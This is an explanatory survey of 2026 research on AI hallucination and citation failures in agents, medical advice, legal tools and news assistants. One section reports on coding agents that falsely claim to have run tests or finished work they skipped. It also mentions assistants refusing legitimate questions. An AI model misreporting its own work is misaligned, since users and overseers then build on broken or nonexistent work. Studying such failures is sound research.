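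### Whether later agents repair false claims

The simple formula for success on long tasks assumed that nothing repairs an agent's mistake once it is made. To test what happens when several models work on the same answer, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three models write in turn about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, each reading the earlier answers. They ran 500 of these chains and, with help from a model judge, scored every answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant that its claims matched reference facts less well.

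In chains of three, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers followed individual claims to see what changed between one answer and the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It remained false | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
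| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed | 1.6% |

Repair was therefore much more common than amplification, but the deletions help explain how the hallucination score could improve while accuracy fell.

The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 exaggerates the benefit of adding models. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama might have scored lower than GPT-5.3 even without seeing the earlier answers. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order in a further experiment, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 writing last, compared with 0.42 writing first, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.79. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

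These models had no search tools, so they could correct a false claim only from memory or by noticing a contradiction. Better closed-book recall could plausibly help with such corrections, but the study doesn't test this because it gives no separate short-answer scores for the three models.

Agents with search tools can also pass errors along. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied research systems that divide work among several agents. In one case, the agent that summarised search results made up a claim, the next agent copied it into its notes, and a third put it in the final report. Only the first agent was unfaithful to what it had read.

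### Citations that don't support the sentence

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open research systems on 20 tasks. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had a supporting one, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

A report can have low citation recall without containing many false statements. The researchers traced each failure to the agent that caused it and counted it as a hallucination if the agent's own input didn't support the sentence. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's failures, 11% of MS-Agent's and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. Most other failures were citation mistakes, such as when MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the original source. Multiplying these shares by each system's failure rate gives a rough estimate that 13% of AI-Q's sentences were hallucinations, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's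 and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent therefore seems to have hallucinated less than AI-Q, even though its citation recall was half as high.

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. Its report-quality score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so a judge of overall quality can easily miss this problem.

Agents made few mistakes when they summarised a single document. MS-Agent made errors in 0.9% of sentences in these summaries, while AI-Q made errors in 62% of sentences when it summarised everything a search had returned. The automatic method behind these figures agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between rates are unreliable.

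The team also tested two simple remedies for AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they told the final writing agent not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Both remedies raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but each average has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

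Companies' leading models have a similar problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to research questions and cite web pages, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
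| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only clicks on the links would find working pages about the right subject and could easily assume the claims were sound.

Onweller and colleagues don't report short-answer scores, so their study doesn't test transfer either. Results from other studies suggest that recall doesn't predict citation quality well. Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled few facts on AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5 Mini recalled few on the closed-book FACTS questions. Yet Haiku had the second-highest citation support of the 14 models, while GPT-5 Mini had one of the lowest.

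More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think that too much information overwhelms the models. Another possibility is that longer research produces more detailed claims, which are harder for any single page to support.

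The scoring rules may also make the citations look worse than they are. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that has no citation, even if the agent meant it to support only the last sentence. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* cites earlier results from DeepResearch Bench, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These tests use different systems, tasks and rules, so the figures don't show whether citations are getting better or worse.

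### False reports about the agent's own work

An agent can report accurately on a task it did badly, or do most of a task well and then falsely claim to have finished the rest. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents (2026)* defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. If a coding agent claims to have run tests it skipped, a user may accept broken code without checking it. Another agent, or the same one in a later session, may also rely on the report and build on work that doesn't exist.

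The researchers began with cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. This is a practical way to find examples, but it can't show how common false reports are, because users won't notice every one and an agent might back down even when its report was accurate. Comparing each report with the log of commands would avoid both problems.

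The paper suggests that training may contribute, because rewards tend to favour working code and claims of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Rewards for short factual answers don't solve this problem. A model could learn to decline questions about obscure birthdays and still report that it ran tests it had skipped. No one has tested whether caution carries over from the first situation to the second.

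### When tools make answers more accurate

Despite these errors, an agent can still be more accurate than the same model answering from memory. Looking facts up produced large gains on SimpleQA Verified and in biographies. The gain was much smaller in Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, which used more familiar topics. Retrieval raised factual accuracy there from 0.792 for a single model to 0.815 in one of the paper's tables, but to only 0.798 in another.

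An agent with search can answer accurately and still cite poorly. If it gives the right year for Brandvik's institute but links to a page that doesn't mention it, a SimpleQA grader marks the answer correct, but the answer fails a citation check. Agents also attempt questions that a model without search would decline or answer in general terms, which gives them more chances to be both useful and wrong.

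How much an agent gains from search depends on how many questions the model can already answer without it. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory. With search, it finds the right page 95% of the time and copies the fact correctly from 95% of those pages, so it gets about 90% right. If training then raises its accuracy from memory to 95%, an agent that always uses the copied answer will still get only about 90% right, and the model would do better without searching.

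## Open-ended advice and real use

Someone who asks for advice may leave out the detail that matters most. The model has to decide what to ask and what to mention, and its later answers build on earlier ones. The person then has to understand the reply and act on it. Advice can go wrong at any of these points without containing a false statement.

In an experiment in late 2024, two volunteers described the same imaginary case of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill, to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other described a terrible headache with the same two other symptoms, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room. A fact-checker would find little to mark as false in the second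 reply, and VeriScore would skip most of it because it is advice.

### Where a correct diagnosis gets lost

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran this experiment as a randomised trial with almost 1,300 members of the public. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong and what to do, while a control group used any other method they liked, usually a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives these results:

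| | Right condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using those models | under 35% | about 44% |

People who used search engines named the right condition more than 40% of the time, so the chatbots' medical knowledge gave their users no advantage.

Some of the loss came from the models rather than the users. Given a complete description, the models nearly always named the condition correctly, which is the part of the task most like a short factual question. But they chose the right level of care from the same descriptions only 56% of the time.

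The much larger loss, from 95% to under 35%, happened in conversation. About half of the mistakes seemed to happen because users left out important information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One person describing a fictional case of gallstones reported severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in wording led to very different answers, and that replies often mixed good and bad suggestions that users couldn't tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

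More medical knowledge could have raised the models' own score on conditions by at most five points. It might have helped more with incomplete descriptions, if it had helped the models recognise which missing detail to ask about.

The participants were acting out illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully. The models in the trial are also old. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the one tested.

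A model that asks more questions may still not ask them at the right time. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on four scripted patients in July 2026. One patient first reported throwing up and wondered about food poisoning, and only later mentioned insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped injection and odd breathing, which together suggest a dangerous complication. In their first replies, all three models gave home-care advice and warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

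In 9 of 12 conversations across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. When the researchers added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, this fell to 0 of 12. The instruction contained no facts about the cases, so the models already had enough knowledge to behave differently. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. Each model saw each case only once under each condition, so the exact counts mean little.

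Newer models have not reliably become better at judging how urgently someone needs care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 case descriptions, ten times each, asking them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The most accurate was o1-mini, a small model from 2024, at 74%, and newer models were no better overall. The study has no short-answer scores, but factual recall improved greatly over the model generations it covers. If recall were what limited the advice, we would expect at least some improvement in the advice too.

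Extra caution wouldn't solve the problem either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for treatment at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such rates depend partly on how the test presents a case.

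### How HealthBench scores a conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests health advice without a live user by having the model write the next reply in an existing conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that some conversations are synthetic, others come from people trying to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

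Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, with no partial credit. The reply's score is its points divided by the total positive points available, as with DR Tulu's rubrics.

Here is an invented list for the headache conversation:

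| Criterion | Points | Migraine reply | Emergency reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to emergency care | 10 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether the pain came on suddenly | 6 | No | No |
| Names possible causes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Treats the symptoms as minor | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The benchmark averages these scores over all conversations. A response loses points for omissions, which is a big advantage over factual precision. But here too, it loses points for a false statement only if a criterion covers it. The criteria assess accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions, so a higher total could come from any of these.

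OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in 2025, compared with 32% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56.9%. OpenAI believes that leading models are close to the highest score that noise in the grading allows. Longer replies also have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI now deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and rewards shorter replies at the same rate, which raises Astra's score to 58.3%.

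Progress is easier to see on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' requests. After a similar length adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Astra 64.7%. Sol and Astra had almost identical BrowseComp scores, so health advice can improve without much change on a short-answer search test. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. But physicians don't usually write chatbot replies, and answers can earn rubric points for detail that a busy clinician would consider unnecessary.

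The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven areas. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B as the judge instead, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported for it at its lowest reasoning setting, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. Yet Gemma also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

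### Errors that patients can't see

A patient who reads a false statement might find a source that contradicts it, but can't tell from the reply alone that a warning about a drug interaction is missing. Judges can miss such gaps too. In an example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and a language model both rated some advice about exercise in pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A test that compared only their verdicts would count this as agreement.

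Physicians in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found hallucinations in fewer than 1% of the responses they rated from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but saw clear differences in how complete the responses were and how well they conveyed urgency. Ten laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and about equally. A developer who relied on users' ratings could easily miss an improvement or decline in the advice.

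A model can also know a fact and fail to use it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models, and all of them recognised changes in medical knowledge more often than they fully used the new knowledge. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Larger and more capable models generally did better on both measures, but this did not reliably close the gap.

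### Follow-up questions and sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Each conversation starts with one of 950 opening questions, and a language model playing the user asks a follow-up after each of the first two replies. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims throughout.

For the first three subjects, software samples five claims from each reply and reads the cited sources in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when in fact their answers must not change over time. For coding, a whole reply fails if it contains an invented package, function or argument. These are the hallucination rates for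 two models:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Models like these do very well on short questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 Thinking, the predecessor of the first model in the table, gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right with search. But answer length can't be the main reason for the contrast with HalluHard, because GPT-5 models also have an error rate of only about 1% on LongFact, whose answers are long. Unlike LongFact, HalluHard asks about obscure material and requires a source for each claim. Without search, a model has to remember what a particular paper or guideline contains, and it can fail even if its claim is true.

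Search helped mostly with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's, partly because many papers were available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. An automatic judge assessed whether sources supported claims, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time.

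Hallucinations became more common as conversations went on in the three subjects with citations. In later replies, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first replies. Follow-up questions may also have been about more obscure details. The hallucination rate fell in coding, where conversations tended to narrow to a specific problem.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models declined to answer these much more often than they abstained in the long conversations, and they declined more reliably when the subject was invented than when it was obscure. A model's caution on short questions may therefore be a poor guide to its caution when advising on a little-known case or guideline, where it has just enough information to guess.

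### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial products that answer lawyers' questions by retrieving legal documents. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that caused failures. There were 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on the court or date, 22 with a false premise and 30 simple questions of fact, such as who wrote an opinion. Legal experts graded every answer by hand.

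An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or left out citations for its main points. Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, incomplete ones to 18% and hallucinated ones to 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers to 42%, incomplete ones to 25% and hallucinated ones to 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions.

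The tools often cited real cases but misstated them. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented a defendant's argument as the court's ruling. When someone asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who only checked that the case existed would miss the error.

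Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error was enough to fail an answer. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a 350-word answer from Lexis+ AI would contain at least one error about 26% of the time, instead of 17%. On this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the difference in error rates between the two products.

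Magesh and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2024, and the companies have since updated their products. HalluHard reuses many of the questions, but its legal results can't update these findings because it tested general-purpose models and scored individual claims instead of whole answers. Neither study gives short-answer scores for the legal products. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search, so retrieval helped, even though the vendors were wrong to promise hallucination-free answers.

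### News answers

In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated the study with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to Radiodays Europe, all the journalists used the same 30 core questions about the news. They graded accuracy, sourcing, context and whether each answer separated fact from opinion.

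The EBU and BBC report that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% (EBU, 2025). The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers, since an answer could state the news correctly and still count because it credited the wrong broadcaster. The EBU and BBC toolkit that accompanies the study also lists refusals to answer legitimate questions and an over-confident tone as possible faults.

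Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the leaders on closed-book questions. The Gemini assistant may have used a different model, but strong recall evidently didn't ensure good sourcing in a product of the same family.

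The assistants may already have been improving. According to ASIS International, 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% in the later one. These figures are from mid-2025 and shouldn't be taken as error rates for current assistants. The EBU has said it wants to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Errors in ordinary use

Developers can measure errors in answers to the questions people actually ask. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automatic monitors that flag possible factual errors in health conversations, which involve billions of messages a week. It reports that the share of replies with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than those in the Astra system card, which OpenAI chose because users had reported an error. But the company doesn't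 give the starting rate or say how often the monitors are wrong.

Physicians also reviewed 3,500 responses and preferred those from GPT-5.5 Instant to those from older models and other physicians. The model was released in May 2026 and is available to free users. The reviewers found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context, which were among the failures that mattered in the Oxford trial. But they were judging finished replies, and no patient had to decide what to do next.

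The mix of questions can also change between two measurements. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of Microsoft Copilot in which nearly one in five health conversations concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms were more common in the evening and at night. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of replies about symptoms and 2% of other health replies. If a fifth of the questions are about symptoms, its overall error rate is 3.6%. Now suppose a better model cuts both rates by a quarter, but people trust it more and the share of questions about symptoms doubles. The overall rate rises to 3.9%, although the model has improved on both kinds of question.

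Even with a constant mix, a new release usually changes much more than short-answer accuracy. GPT-5.5 Instant asks for context more often and is better at recognising emergencies, so a fall in flagged errors after its release can't be attributed to better recall. The Oxford trial assigned people at random to chatbots or other methods, but didn't compare versions of one model that differed only in factual accuracy. Researchers could use the same design to make that comparison, assigning volunteers at random to a chatbot from before or after training on short questions and recording what they typed, what the model replied and what they decided to do.
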